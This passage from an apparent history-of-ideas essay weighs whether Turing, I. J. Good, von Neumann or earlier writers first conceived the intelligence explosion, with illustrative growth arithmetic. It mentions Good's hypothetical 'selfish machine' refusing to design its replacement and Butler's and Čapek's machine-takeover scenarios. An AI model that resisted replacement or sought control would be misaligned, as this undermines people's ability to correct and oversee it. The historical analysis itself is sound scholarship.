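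A less familiar passage later in the paper supports the defence at least as well. Turing considered a machine with a system of logic built in. At every stage it would have many permissible steps, and its choices among them would make the difference "between a brilliant and a footling reasoner". Rules could guide those choices, such as never using a slower method once it has proved another to be quicker. A teacher might supply some of these rules, but "others may be produced by the machine itself", for example by generalising from experience. A machine that discovers how to reason better could use that improved ability to discover more such rules. Turing did not say that it would, but that is a small inference from what he wrote.

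Turing then addressed the apparent paradox of a machine that changes its own rules by learning, even though those rules describe everything it will ever do. He answered that the rules that change are "of a rather less pretentious kind", and suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. He presumably meant that ordinary laws change while the Constitution stays the same. Permanent rules need not limit self-improvement, since they could be no more than the wiring that makes a computer obey its instructions, which would leave the whole program open to revision.

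Turing also wrote in this paper of machines "cleverer again, and so on". He was comparing machines that might exist, and did not suggest that any of them would build the next, although the phrase sounds like a description of a series of ever better machines. He was discussing Gödel's theorem, which he took up again in the 1951 talk. The theorem may make a mathematician feel superior to a given machine, but Turing pointed out that this is a triumph over only one machine, and that another might be cleverer than the mathematician.

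### The child machine

Turing's main practical proposal in 1950 was to write a program that imitated a child's mind and then educate it. Copeland connects this with the 1948 report, in which Turing described the infant cortex as an "unorganised machine" that suitable training could organise. The proposal was his solution to the problem of how people could write such a large program.

Turing reckoned that he could produce about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working steadily at that rate for fifty years would produce

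60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 billion digits,

which is about the amount he thought a machine would need to play the imitation game well. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable", he wrote. Anyone who expected machines to become better programmers than people had an obvious method to offer, which was to write enough of the program for the machine to help with the rest. Five pages or so earlier, Turing had said that machines could soon help to write their own programs. Yet his more expeditious method was education, and he assumed that the work of educating the machine would be much the same as for a human child.

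Education was partly Turing's way of having the machine program itself, as a defender might argue, since a machine that learns alters its own rules. But this argument leaves out acceleration. If a child machine needs about as much teaching as a child, its growing skill shortens the rest of its education no more than a child's does.

Turing thought the first child machine would probably be poor. An experimenter would have to teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. He expected this process to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who traced the cause of a weakness could probably think of a mutation to correct it.

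In this process, intelligence designs better and better learning machines. The only change needed to turn it into Good's process is to make one of the machines the experimenter. Turing's experimenter is a person, who does not become more intelligent from one machine to the next.

An early program shows that a child machine need not get better at learning. In 1951 Anthony Oettinger, a Cambridge programmer influenced by Turing's paper, wrote a program that went shopping in a simulated street of eight shops. Copeland reports that Oettinger called it a "child machine". When sent for something it had never bought, the program tried shops at random and memorised a few of the goods in each. When it next had to fetch one of those goods, it went straight to the right shop. It learned where to find things, but its ability to learn did not improve, however many errands it ran.

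### The atomic pile

Turing's comparison with an atomic pile, an early name for a nuclear reactor, is the only passage in these texts about runaway growth. It appears in the 1950 paper, where he returns to an objection by Ada Lovelace. She had written in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing suggested picturing such a machine as a piano string, which responds briefly when a person strikes it with an idea and then falls silent.

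He then compared an idea to a neutron entering an atomic pile. If the pile is below the critical size, the neutron causes a disturbance that dies away. If the pile is large enough, the disturbance will very likely grow "until the whole pile is destroyed". Turing thought that most human minds were "subcritical", because an idea presented to them prompts on average less than one idea in reply. A "smallish proportion" were supercritical, and in these a single idea might lead to a whole theory of "secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas". He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical too.

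The arithmetic is the same as for the machine whose gains in design skill shrink at every step. If each idea prompts *k* others on average, and *k* is less than 1, the total, counting the original idea, is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1/(1 − *k*).

If *k* is 0.5, one idea leads to a total of two, including the original. The total is ten if *k* is 0.9 and a hundred if *k* is 0.99. Once *k* reaches 1, the total has no limit, although it may grow slowly. When *k* is exactly 1, each round adds one idea on average, so a hundred rounds produce a hundred ideas, compared with about 138,000 when *k* is 1.1.

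In Turing's comparison, ideas multiply, whereas in an intelligence explosion the ability to produce better designers multiplies. The shared arithmetic makes the pile look like an early model of the intelligence explosion, but the neutrons in a pile do not make it bigger. The multiplication factor *k* stays the same until someone adds more material, however many neutrons pass through.

Turing's remarks about people support this distinction. If a smallish proportion of human minds are already supercritical, being supercritical in his sense has not caused an intelligence explosion. A gifted mathematician may develop one suggestion into a large theory and still have much the same mind afterwards.

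Turing's comparison can be extended to a mind that improves itself. Suppose each idea in a mind leads on average to 0.9 others (*k* = 0.9), and every new suggestion also leads to an insight about how to think that raises *k* by 0.02. The first suggestion yields ten ideas, the second 12.5, and the next three about 17, 25 and 50. By the sixth, *k* has reached 1, the number of ideas has no limit, and the mind has become supercritical. Turing's paper contains both the idea of a supercritical mind and the idea that machines could modify their own programs to be more effective, but he did not combine them. The two passages are several pages apart and answer different objections.

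Turing then compared explaining the mind to peeling an onion, and said that he meant both comparisons not as convincing arguments but as "recitations tending to produce belief". He gave no direct answer to his question about machines. Still, the passage shows that by 1950 he had connected machine thought with a process that feeds on itself and grows without limit, and had done so in print.

### What Hall credits to Turing

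John Storrs Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007) begins its analysis of machines that improve themselves with Turing's 1950 paper. In Hall's account, Turing proposed a child machine that people could teach "in the human manner to attain adult human-level intelligence". Hall then describes decades of failed attempts to follow "Turing's advice" and build a program that learns without limit. He thus treats self-improving AI as a continuation of the child machine.

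Hall credits Turing with the teachable machine, which is less than the strongest case for Turing requires. Hall associates the search for "open-ended self-improvement" with the mathematician John von Neumann, and cites the later writers Vernor Vinge and Nick Bostrom for the fear that a machine might improve too quickly for people to control. Hall does not mention Good.

Hall also gives a reason not to read too much into the child machine. If people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, that machine could presumably build its own equal, but it does not follow that either the people or the machine could improve without limit. Educating a child machine to adulthood would show only that it could catch up with people. Hall notes that learning programs had run "out of steam" at disappointingly low levels, and that some researchers called the hope of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap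 fallacy".

Hall rejects that conclusion, and his reason supports the case for Turing. He finds no upper limit to what the scientific community as a whole can learn, even if each scientist is limited, and he thinks that science and technology have improved themselves through positive feedback. A machine that imitated a whole community of researchers could do the same. Turing's 1948 idea of a "cultural search" also treats the discovery of new techniques as the work of the community. Replacing the people in that community with machines and adding Hall's feedback gives something close to an intelligence explosion. But the feedback is Hall's addition, and Turing brought up the community to explain why an individual discovers so little.

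### Whether the pieces amount to the idea

A defender of Turing can combine his statements into one argument. A computer can imitate any other machine, so a better thinker may need only a better program. Writing programs is intellectual work, and in 1950 Turing hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". In 1947 he had already expected them to take over the work of the ACE's programmers. Machines could also modify their own programs and judge the changes by the results. The defender can conclude that machines will one day write better programs than people can, including better programs for writing programs, and that progress may then become supercritical.

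Turing had written down every premise of this argument before 1951, but the conclusion is missing from his writings. The defender can add that Turing would have had little difficulty seeing it, since he had proved theorems about machines that operate on descriptions of machines. He may have thought the conclusion too obvious to mention, or too fantastic for the audiences he was trying to persuade.

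This is a fair argument about what Turing could have thought, but it is weaker evidence of what he did think, because the conclusion looks obvious mainly to people who have already met it. He used the premises for other purposes. The passage about the masters is about jobs. He used the self-altering tables and the pile to answer the claim that machines only follow orders, and the search for programs to illustrate what he meant by initiative. He also had good opportunities to draw the conclusion. When he considered how much programming a machine would do on its own, he expected little of it, and when he needed a faster way to write a billion digits of program, he proposed using a teacher.

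The table scores the three main texts on the four elements. "Hinted" means a sympathetic reader can find the element in the text but Turing did not state it.

| Text | Machines exceed humans | A machine works on machine design or its own program | The result is better at that work, so the step repeats | The repetition makes progress explosive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 lecture | Hinted: the pupil adds more than he learned from his master | Stated | Hinted: the tables that do the altering can themselves be altered | Absent |
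| 1948 report | Hinted: mankind may have "rivals in intellectual power" | Stated | Hinted: old routines serve in new ones, and a machine searches for programs | Absent |
| 1950 paper | Hinted: machines may compete in every intellectual field | Stated | Hinted: the machine finds its own rules for reasoning | Hinted: ideas multiply without limit, but designers do not |

Turing's 1951 talk strengthens the case because in it he says outright that machines would surpass people. Across the texts, he states two of the four elements but only hints at the two that distinguish an intelligence explosion from a machine that learns well and rewrites its own program.

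Few people at the time could have read Turing's writings on machine intelligence together. According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, the 1947 lecture and the 1948 report were unpublished while he was alive, and the 1950 paper in *Mind* was his first properly published work on the subject. Sir Charles Darwin, the director of the National Physical Laboratory, dismissed the report as a "schoolboy's essay", and it did not appear in print until 1968. According to *Turing Sources*, the lecture was published in 1986. If priority depends on publication, the case for Turing before Good's 1965 paper rests almost entirely on the 1950 paper. In that paper, the machine helps to write its own programs, but a human experimenter designs the next machine.

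## The case for Good

Good gave a machine the job that Turing had given to a human experimenter. In his IBM report of June 1959, people build a good enough machine and have it design a better one, and he expected an "explosion" to follow. By 1965 he had turned this into an argument with a definition, a conclusion and a name. This makes the case for Good simpler than the case for Turing, which has to be assembled from passages about other things. The case for Good has two weak points. He later cited a sentence from 1951 as if it already contained the idea, and in 1965 he called the explosion unquestionable, although his premises show only that it could happen.

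### The threshold of 1951

Hartree's book *Calculating Instruments and Machines* grew out of lectures he gave at the University of Illinois in 1948. He kept an open mind on the "exciting" question of whether anyone would build machines that think for themselves. *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* (Good, 1951) interpreted thinking for themselves as handling symbols in an unpredictable but useful way. Good argued that if a future machine could do that, a machine from before 1948 presumably could too, though less conveniently, because it only needed a suitable program. The program would also need a source of chance, such as random numbers in the machine's store.

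Good thought that such a machine, nearly human or perhaps superhuman, could become "a modern oracle". He thought it would probably cross the threshold from being a person's intellectual inferior to being their superior "if the machine could do its own programming". He then moved on, remarking that such speculations would not have suited the book's matter-of-fact style.

In a 1950 paper, Turing discussed both halves of this sentence but did not connect them. He said that machines would soon help to write their own programs, and he hoped that they would compete with people in every intellectual field. Good's new contribution was to connect the two. He may have meant that programming itself would make the machine superior, because it could keep revising itself. Or he may have meant that programming was only a sign of superiority, because it was the part of the work that still needed a person,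 and a machine that could also program would no longer depend on people. He did not say what would happen after the machine crossed the threshold.

### The explosion of 1959

Most of Good's lecture at IBM was about the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons with which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped to make a machine form new concepts. Good discussed the explosion at the very end of the printed report. He supposed that people had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and had used it to design an even better one. Then, he wrote, an "explosion" would "clearly occur". People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. The result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, so the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

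Good added that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near "the critical size", a term Turing had applied to the atomic pile. If so, the transition from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones would be very short. Good therefore thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

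These two paragraphs add a machine that produces a better machine, which Turing's pile lacked. In Turing's comparison, ideas multiply in a mind that stays the same. The natural reading of Good is that the better machine designs a better one still, though he described only the first step and left his readers to work out the rest. A sceptic could therefore take his "explosion" to mean a flood of scientific results from one very fast machine. But Good placed the explosion at the moment when the machine starts to design machines, and a merely fast machine could solve problems quickly without designing any.

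Good may have spoken these lines in the December 1958 lecture or added them when he wrote it up, so June 1959 is the safe date.

### A machine that learns its own construction

In the 1962 essay, Good explained how people might build the machine that starts the process. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but human forms account for only about a million of them. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much, but going from there to "the baby Newton and better" would add only a small percentage to that cost. People could educate this machine, teach it "its own construction", and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

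The 1959 version has a gap, because high intelligence alone doesn't enable anyone to build a better mind. Newton could not have designed a more intelligent version of himself, because nobody knew how his mind worked. Good's machine fills this gap because it would be taught how it was built.

Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an explosive development "in science". He expected medicine to advance rapidly from month to month, and thought that machines might push human scientists into the background. This is slightly different from an intelligence explosion. If one machine of fixed ability did a century's research in a year, science would develop explosively while the machine's intelligence stayed the same. Good first said in 1965 that intelligence itself would explode.

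### The argument of 1965

Good put the whole argument of the 1965 paper into two sentences. It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be far better than any person at designing machines.
4. It could therefore design machines better than itself.
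5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good left out step 3 because it follows directly from the first two. In step 4 he wrote only "even better machines", which in context must mean better than the ultraintelligent machine.

Step 4 needs another premise, because a machine could be a far better designer than any person and still fail to improve on its own design if that design were exceptionally good. The obvious premise is that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine. If people could design that machine, a better designer should be able to design a better one.

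But people might build an ultraintelligent machine without designing it from scratch. In 1959 Good thought it might be possible to copy the structure of the brain without understanding it, and in 1965 he still expected that people would probably model the first ultraintelligent machine on themselves, with vast artificial neural circuits. Suppose that engineers copied a gifted person's brain neuron by neuron and ran the copy a thousand times as fast. The copy would easily outdo the engineers at design, since it would have a thousand hours for each of theirs. But to improve on its own brain, it would have to understand something that evolution had produced and the engineers had only copied. With so much time it might well succeed, but Good's definition does not guarantee that it would.

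If step 4 is true of every ultraintelligent machine, the step repeats, because any machine better than an ultraintelligent machine is also ultraintelligent and can design a still better one. Good made this point in his introduction, where he wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines and that he could not guess what principles they would use. This is his clearest statement of the third element in any of the four texts.

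Good also called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In his conclusions he gave the intelligence explosion as the reason, but the claim could be true even if the explosion never happened. A machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at inventing, even if it never improves.

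"Unquestionably" applies only to what would follow once such a machine existed. Good was less sure that anyone would build one, and his forecasts became more cautious. In 1959 he estimated that a "really useful" artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. This assumed that one would be built within a century, which he thought "odds on". In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he wrote only that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, which counts against his forecasts, but his argument does not depend on when the machine is built.

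### What "unquestionably" assumes

Whether a series of ever better machines becomes an explosion depends on the size and speed of the improvements. Good gave no figures for either, so the figures below are illustrative. The first machine has an ability of 1. In each generation, one machine designs the next, and the first generation takes one period of time.

| Assumption | Ability after 25 generations | Time taken |
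|---|---|---|
| Gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each generation taking one period | Just under 2 | 25 periods |
| Gains of 10% a generation, each taking one period | 10.8 | 25 periods |
| Gains of 10%, with design time shrinking in proportion to ability | 10.8 | About 10 periods |
| Gains of 10%, but each new design is 20% harder than the last | 10.8 | About 86 periods |

In the first case, the halving series, step 4 always holds, but no machine is ever twice as able as the first, so step 5 does not follow from step 4.

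In the second case ability grows by 10% each generation without limit, reaching about 10.8 times its starting level after 25 generations. Whether this is explosive depends on how long a generation takes. If each takes two years, ability grows by about 5% a year, which would hardly fit Good's 1962 definition of the word, "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". If each takes a month, ability triples in a year.

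The third case is the most dramatic. A machine that is 10% more able finishes its design in 1/1.1 of the time, so the total time for an endless series of generations is

1 + 1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + 1/1.1³ + … = 1/(1 − 1/1.1) = 11 periods.

If the first generation takes two years, the first 25 generations take 20 years and multiply ability by about 10.8. The next 25 multiply it by 10.8 again in less than two years, and the entire infinite series would end within 22 years. Physical limits would eventually stop the growth, so no real machine could complete the series. But someone who watched only the first ten years would see ability not quite double, and might reasonably conclude that there was no explosion.

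In the last case, the machines keep getting better at design, but the difficulty of the designs grows faster than the machines' ability. Each generation takes about 9% longer than the one before. If the first generation takes two years, the tenfold improvement takes about 170 years.

Education could also slow the process. Good expected people to teach the first ultraintelligent machine through reward and punishment, much as they teach a child. If every new machine needed twenty years of schooling, 25 generations would take 500 years, no matter how good the designs were. He wanted the machine to be good at ordinary language partly so that its instructor could teach it rapidly, but he did not estimate how long the teaching would take. An old machine might instead pass its knowledge directly to its successor. Good had suggested in 1962 that machines could communicate closely enough to act as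 one, though he did not apply this to training the next generation.

Good's argument therefore makes an intelligence explosion a serious possibility, but it needs a further premise about the size and speed of the improvements. He may have thought this premise too obvious to mention. A machine that "far" surpasses the people who built it starts with a large advantage, and he expected electronic parts to be much faster than neurons, so the early improvements would probably be quick. The gains could still shrink later.

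### Bowden, selfish machines and the ceiling

In August 1962 the physicist B. V. Bowden argued on British television against building a machine only as intelligent as a person, because people can make human brains more easily "by the usual method". Good thought this showed that highly intelligent people could overlook the intelligence explosion. He conceded that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price.

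Good estimated that simulating every neuron in a man might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars a neuron. Nobody would pay that for a machine that could only do the work of an ordinary person. But if another hundred billion bought a machine that far surpassed everyone alive, Bowden's objection would only be a reason not to stop at the human level.

The reply depends on the factor of two, and Good's evidence for it was weak. His 1962 remark that a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than an ordinary baby is plausible, because geniuses do not have much larger brains than other people. But a machine that far surpasses Newton might cost much more, and doubling the number of neurons does not look like enough to produce one. Good cited an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human, and joked that perhaps some whales were ultraintelligent. In 1959 he had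 noted that the chimpanzee's cortex has almost as many neurons as the human one. Both comparisons suggest that organisation matters more than size. If so, the extra cost would depend on how hard it was to find a better organisation, and nobody could estimate that cost in 1965.

Another objection was that a machine might refuse to cooperate. In 1962 Good considered a selfish machine that did not want to design a much better machine to replace it, and in 1965 he mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refused for fear of losing its job. Both times he answered that people could let the machine improve itself, for example by becoming larger or acquiring new equipment, and that it could gradually change "out of all recognition".

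This removes the machine's motive for refusing, but it changes the process. A machine that designs a successor can start again from a better plan, whereas one that adds equipment has to keep working while it changes, and may be stuck with its original plan. Enlargement might also fail for a reason Good raised in a note to the 1962 essay, that a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise. But he preferred an anatomical explanation for the limits of human brains. Neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much "noise" in their signals, and heads about as large as they can be without making people top-heavy. A machine doesn't have to carry its brain on a body, so if Good's explanation is right, it could grow well beyond the human limit.

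Good took the possibility of a ceiling on machine intelligence most seriously. He wrote in 1962 that people might have to be satisfied with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for jobs like retrieving information. Such machines would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of the results would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed, but gave no separate argument for those odds. He suggested that if there was a ceiling, artificially bred human geniuses might remove it.

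The ceiling he had in mind lay below the best human work. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine rules out such a ceiling, because any machine that meets the definition has already passed it, but it doesn't rule out a higher one. If machines could reach at most ten times human ability, the first ultraintelligent machine might design a few better ones, and then the improvements would stop. Good's 1962 reply does not cover this case, and he did not discuss it alongside his 1965 argument.

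An editor's note at the end of the 1962 essay raises a related difficulty. Some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research, but the point would matter most if designing better minds were one of these problems, as in the last row of the table. The editor also thought human scientists might have an advantage in some of these fields, because they could draw on experiences that nobody could translate into machine language.

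### Good's references to his own work

Good began to claim a history for the idea in 1962. In note 10 of his essay, attached to the words "explosive development in science", he cited his IBM report and page 107 of the 1951 volume of the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, which contains the sentence about a machine that does its own programming. In 1965 he added the 1962 essay to these sources, citing the review of Hartree, the IBM report and the essay beside the term "intelligence explosion" (references 22, 34 and 44).

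The 1959 report is an exception to this pattern. Its 25 references include two other pieces by Good, but not his 1951 review of Hartree. So when he first wrote about an explosion, he did not present it as something he had already said in 1951.

Good's later citations of the sentence are some evidence of what he meant, since he knew his own mind better than his readers did and a book review gave him little room to develop the thought. But they come at least eleven years after the sentence, when he had the whole argument in mind, and they cannot change what he wrote. A website of quotations now files the sentence under "recursive self-improvement". The sentence contains nothing about explosive progress, and it supports that label only if programming is what makes the machine superior and being superior makes it a better programmer.

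Crediting Good with the idea of an intelligence explosion for a 1951 remark about a machine doing its own programming would also mean judging him more generously than Turing. Turing had made a similar remark in 1950, with more detail about how the machine would do it. The table applies the four elements to Good's texts as strictly as the earlier table did to Turing's, and it uses "hinted" in the same sense.

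| Text | Machines exceed humans | A machine works on machine design or its own program | The result is better at that work, so the step repeats | The repetition makes progress explosive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 review | Stated as a possibility | Stated as a possibility | Hinted: self-programming may be what makes the machine superior | Absent |
| 1959 report | Hinted: people hand over all the problems of science | Stated | Hinted: a machine designs a better machine | Stated |
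| 1962 essay | Stated | Stated | Hinted: a machine might replace itself with a much better one | Stated, but of science |
| 1965 paper | Stated in the definition | Stated | Stated: ultraintelligent machines design all later ones | Stated |

On this strict reading, only the 1965 paper states all four. The 1959 report still comes much closer than anything by Turing, because Good put the designing machine and the explosion in consecutive sentences and made the machine the cause of the explosion. The reader has to supply only the obvious step between them.

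### The date of the 1965 paper

Good based the 1965 paper on two talks, one in October 1962 at a conference on biocommunications at the University of California, Los Angeles, and one in January 1963 at the winter meetings of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964.

That volume is the sixth in the series *Advances in Computers*. Writers date it, and Good's paper with it, to either 1965 or 1966, depending on whether they go by the copyright or the publisher's catalogue. The volume carries a 1965 copyright, which Virginia Tech repeated when it reissued Good's paper as a technical report in 2005. The online bibliography dblp also lists *Advances in Computers, Volume 6* (1965) under that year. The publisher's catalogue, however, gives the publication date of Alt and Rubinoff's *Advances in Computers*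 (1966) as 1 January 1966.

Some people knew of Good's work before either date. Howard Campaigne, a mathematician at the US National Security Agency, spoke about intelligent machines at a conference on 16 September 1964. *Time Is*, the printed version of the talk, lists a paper by Good dated May 1963 on the "Economical Construction of an Ultra-Intelligent Machine", which was probably the draft Good had completed in April. Campaigne also credited Good with the remark about the last invention, but he applied it to a machine that could learn without limit and did not mention machines that design better machines.

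## The case that neither was first

Other people wrote about machines that build machines, or surpass their makers, well before Good's 1965 paper, and some before Turing. Muehlhauser compiled his timeline partly to show this. He concluded that such ideas "did not appear all at once in the minds of a Few Great Men", but changed gradually as they passed from mind to mind over many decades. When a reader doubted that the history was worth the effort, Muehlhauser answered that it could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and help people estimate how often thinkers reach the same conclusion independently.

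The timeline is good evidence that neither Turing nor Good was the first to write about the dangers of AI, including arms races, machines that obey orders too literally, and the difficulty of switching a clever machine off. But for the intelligence explosion, Muehlhauser names only one precursor to Good, the mathematician John von Neumann, who he thinks "came very close" to the idea in 1949. A list of dates also can't show that these authors influenced one another, since some may never have read the others' work.

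### Von Neumann's threshold

Von Neumann, who helped design some of the first electronic computers, wanted a general theory of automata, a word he used for both computers and living things. He read *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena on 20 September 1948, and *Von Neumann's contributions to automata theory* lists it in the symposium volume that Wiley published in 1951. In December 1949 he gave five lectures on the subject at the University of Illinois. These came out after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), which Arthur Burks edited and completed.

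In the last Illinois lecture, von Neumann described two seemingly obvious beliefs that contradict each other. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and to build another machine it would need a complete description of that machine and rules for assembling it, so one would expect each generation of machines to be simpler than the last. Yet living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over the course of evolution their descendants have become far more complicated.

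Von Neumann's solution was a threshold number of parts. An automaton below it can build only simpler automata, but one above it can build its equal or better. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions, if the parts were simple and came in one or two dozen kinds. Above this "critical size", he said, the process of automata building automata could "become explosive" if properly arranged, with each one producing others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself".

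This sounds much like Good's idea, and von Neumann said it almost ten years before Good's IBM report. Whether the two ideas are the same depends on where the extra complexity comes from.

Von Neumann imagined an automaton floating among an unlimited supply of spare parts. Its builder reads a coded description of any machine and assembles that machine, using up the description. Its copier duplicates descriptions, and its controller runs the other two. Suppose the automaton starts with a description of itself. The controller has the copier make two copies, has the builder construct a new automaton from one, and attaches the other to the new automaton, which can then do the same. Burks points out that this leaves the parent without a description, so it can't reproduce again. If the copier makes three copies, the parent can keep one, and one automaton becomes two, then four, then eight.

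Von Neumann's builder can make a machine more complicated than itself, but only from a description of that machine, and von Neumann accepted that the description is as complex as the machine. The builder does no designing, whereas the machine in Good's argument has to come up with the description.

In von Neumann's lecture, new descriptions arise only by chance. He added a fourth unit, which could be any machine, to the automaton and considered what would happen if one element of the description changed at random. A change in the description of the builder, copier or controller makes the next generation sterile. A change in the description of the fourth unit produces offspring with an altered fourth unit, which they pass on. Organisms inherit mutations in the same way, and the university course notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* accordingly present the threshold as a scheme for evolving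 machines.

The changes that survive in this example leave the building and copying parts unchanged. Like the draughts program, a line of automata whose fourth unit is a calculator might keep getting better at its task without getting any better at producing improvements.

Suppose that every automaton makes one copy of itself a day, and that one copy in a million happens to have a better calculator. After twenty days there are 2²⁰ automata, or about a million, and one of them is probably an improvement. Its descendants copy themselves at the same rate and with the same odds, so they need about another twenty days to produce the next improvement. The number of automata grows exponentially, while the ability of the best ones goes up by one step about every twenty days.

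### Whether complexity can stand for intelligence

One objection to von Neumann's claim is that he was discussing complexity, not intelligence. A heap of scrap may be complex in that it takes a long time to describe. But von Neumann said that by "complication" he meant the "potentiality to do things", and that an object has the highest degree of it if it can do very difficult and involved things. By this measure, a machine that can prove hard theorems is more complicated than one that can't, which weakens the objection. He admitted that the concept was vague and that nobody yet knew how to measure it.

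The objection that reproduction is not design is stronger, although von Neumann later came closer to answering it. In the autumn of 1952 he began a manuscript on the theory of automata, which Burks printed as the second part of the book. He asked there whether automata that build automata can progress to more complicated and more efficient types. In a short passage on evolution, he wrote that there would be no difficulty in giving an automaton logical devices that altered its inherited description in response to what had happened to it. Such an automaton would revise the plans for its own successor, which is the second of the four elements, and the revision would no longer rely on chance. He called this a step in the right direction that needed a great deal more analysis, and promised to say more later. He stopped work on the manuscript in about 1953, with the design of the automaton unfinished.

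*From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, argues that von Neumann saw reproduction and evolution as a way to produce complex automata that could solve real problems. If so, his purpose was close to Good's. But the manuscript page it cites supports this only in part. There, von Neumann asks whether an automaton could perform other tasks besides reproducing itself, and whether automata could become more efficient, but he doesn't say that these are the reasons he wants them to reproduce.

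Von Neumann also didn't predict in these lectures that machines would surpass people. In the fourth Illinois lecture, he called living automata much better suited to their surroundings than any artificial ones. He thought engineers might be fairly close to the limit of what they could build without a new theory of information, though he warned that such statements "can sound awfully ridiculous 5 years later".

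Von Neumann's exact words are also in some doubt. The recording of the Illinois lectures was poor and no longer exists, and he never corrected the typescript, which had gaps and unintelligible passages. Burks edited it using two sets of listeners' notes, and he says he often had to use his own words. So "explosive" may be von Neumann's word or Burks's. Either way, it reached print in 1966, after Good's paper. The Hixon lecture, published in 1951, is milder and doesn't mention an explosion. In the passage that Muehlhauser quotes, it places the threshold at the point where automata can reproduce themselves "or even construct higher entities".

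### McCulloch's learning machines

In 1952, the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch restated von Neumann's proposal that a sufficiently complex machine could assemble another like itself and put a program into it. He probably did so in *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, a talk he gave in New York that September. He added his own idea that, since the machine could learn, it could make other machines "better adapted to its environment", or machines that changed as the environment did.

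Learning takes the place of random mutation here. If a machine learns that its neighbourhood has become short of copper, it can build a successor that uses less of it. McCulloch therefore has the complete second element, in a form close to the one von Neumann was sketching at about the same time. The successor can also learn and build, so the process can repeat.

But although the successor that uses less copper is better adapted to its environment, it may be no better than its parent at designing the next machine. McCulloch also didn't mention machines surpassing people or progress speeding up in his restatement. The talk was mainly about something else. The abstract of the printed version, *Toward some circuitry of ethical robots* (1956), describes a circuit that could learn the rules and winning moves of a game like chess by playing against opponents who quit whenever someone made an illegal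 or losing move.

In *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, McCulloch came nearer to predicting that machines would overtake people. He wrote that a new revolution would "replace brains with machines" and that it threatened thinkers with technological unemployment. Competition, he wrote, would force people to foster the evolution of these machines. One could combine this passage with his restatement of von Neumann, as Turing's defenders combine Turing's writings, but McCulloch did not. The passage also describes people, not the machines themselves, fostering the machines' evolution.

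### Butler's successors

The novelist Samuel Butler had the idea of a machine takeover long before electronic computers existed, and Turing cited him in 1951 when predicting that machines would take control. In "Darwin Among the Machines" (1863), Butler wrote that people were "creating our own successors" by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves. As Muehlhauser quotes him, he expected machines eventually to "hold the real supremacy over the world", and he recommended destroying them all immediately.

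Butler's machines exceed humans, but humans do all the improving. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) goes slightly further, with a treatise whose author argues that machines have a reproductive system because other machines make most of them. To the objection that people have to arrange this, he replies that red clover needs a bee to help it reproduce, and nobody says that clover therefore has no reproductive system. The joke anticipates von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines by three-quarters of a century. A lathe can cut parts for a better lathe, but in Butler's account a person still has to design it. The treatise's author also observes that machines are developing much faster than animals and plants, but human inventors account for the speed.

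In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which Muehlhauser also lists, robots take over and kill everyone except one man. But the formula for making robots has been destroyed and they can't work it out themselves, so they can't produce any successors.

### What the machines design in Campbell's story

*The Last Evolution*, a story by the American science fiction writer John W. Campbell, comes much closer to Good's idea. It appeared in the August 1932 issue of *Amazing Stories*, when Turing was twenty and Good was fifteen (Campbell, 1932).

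The story takes place in 2538. About two million people are left, most of them idle, and thinking machines do all the work. A few human scientists still do research alongside the machines. When invaders from another star begin to wipe out life on Earth, the machines design a series of new machines as they try to defend their makers.

| Builder | New machine | What is new about it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the science machines, working together for a day | F-1 | A brain that combines all the sciences |
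| F-1 | F-2 | Runs on the complete conversion of matter into energy, and has unlimited memory |
| F-2 | C-R-U-1 | A ruler that coordinates other machines |
| F-2, using a giant power plant that it has built | A golden sphere of pure force | Can grow by itself, and is beyond the invaders' understanding |

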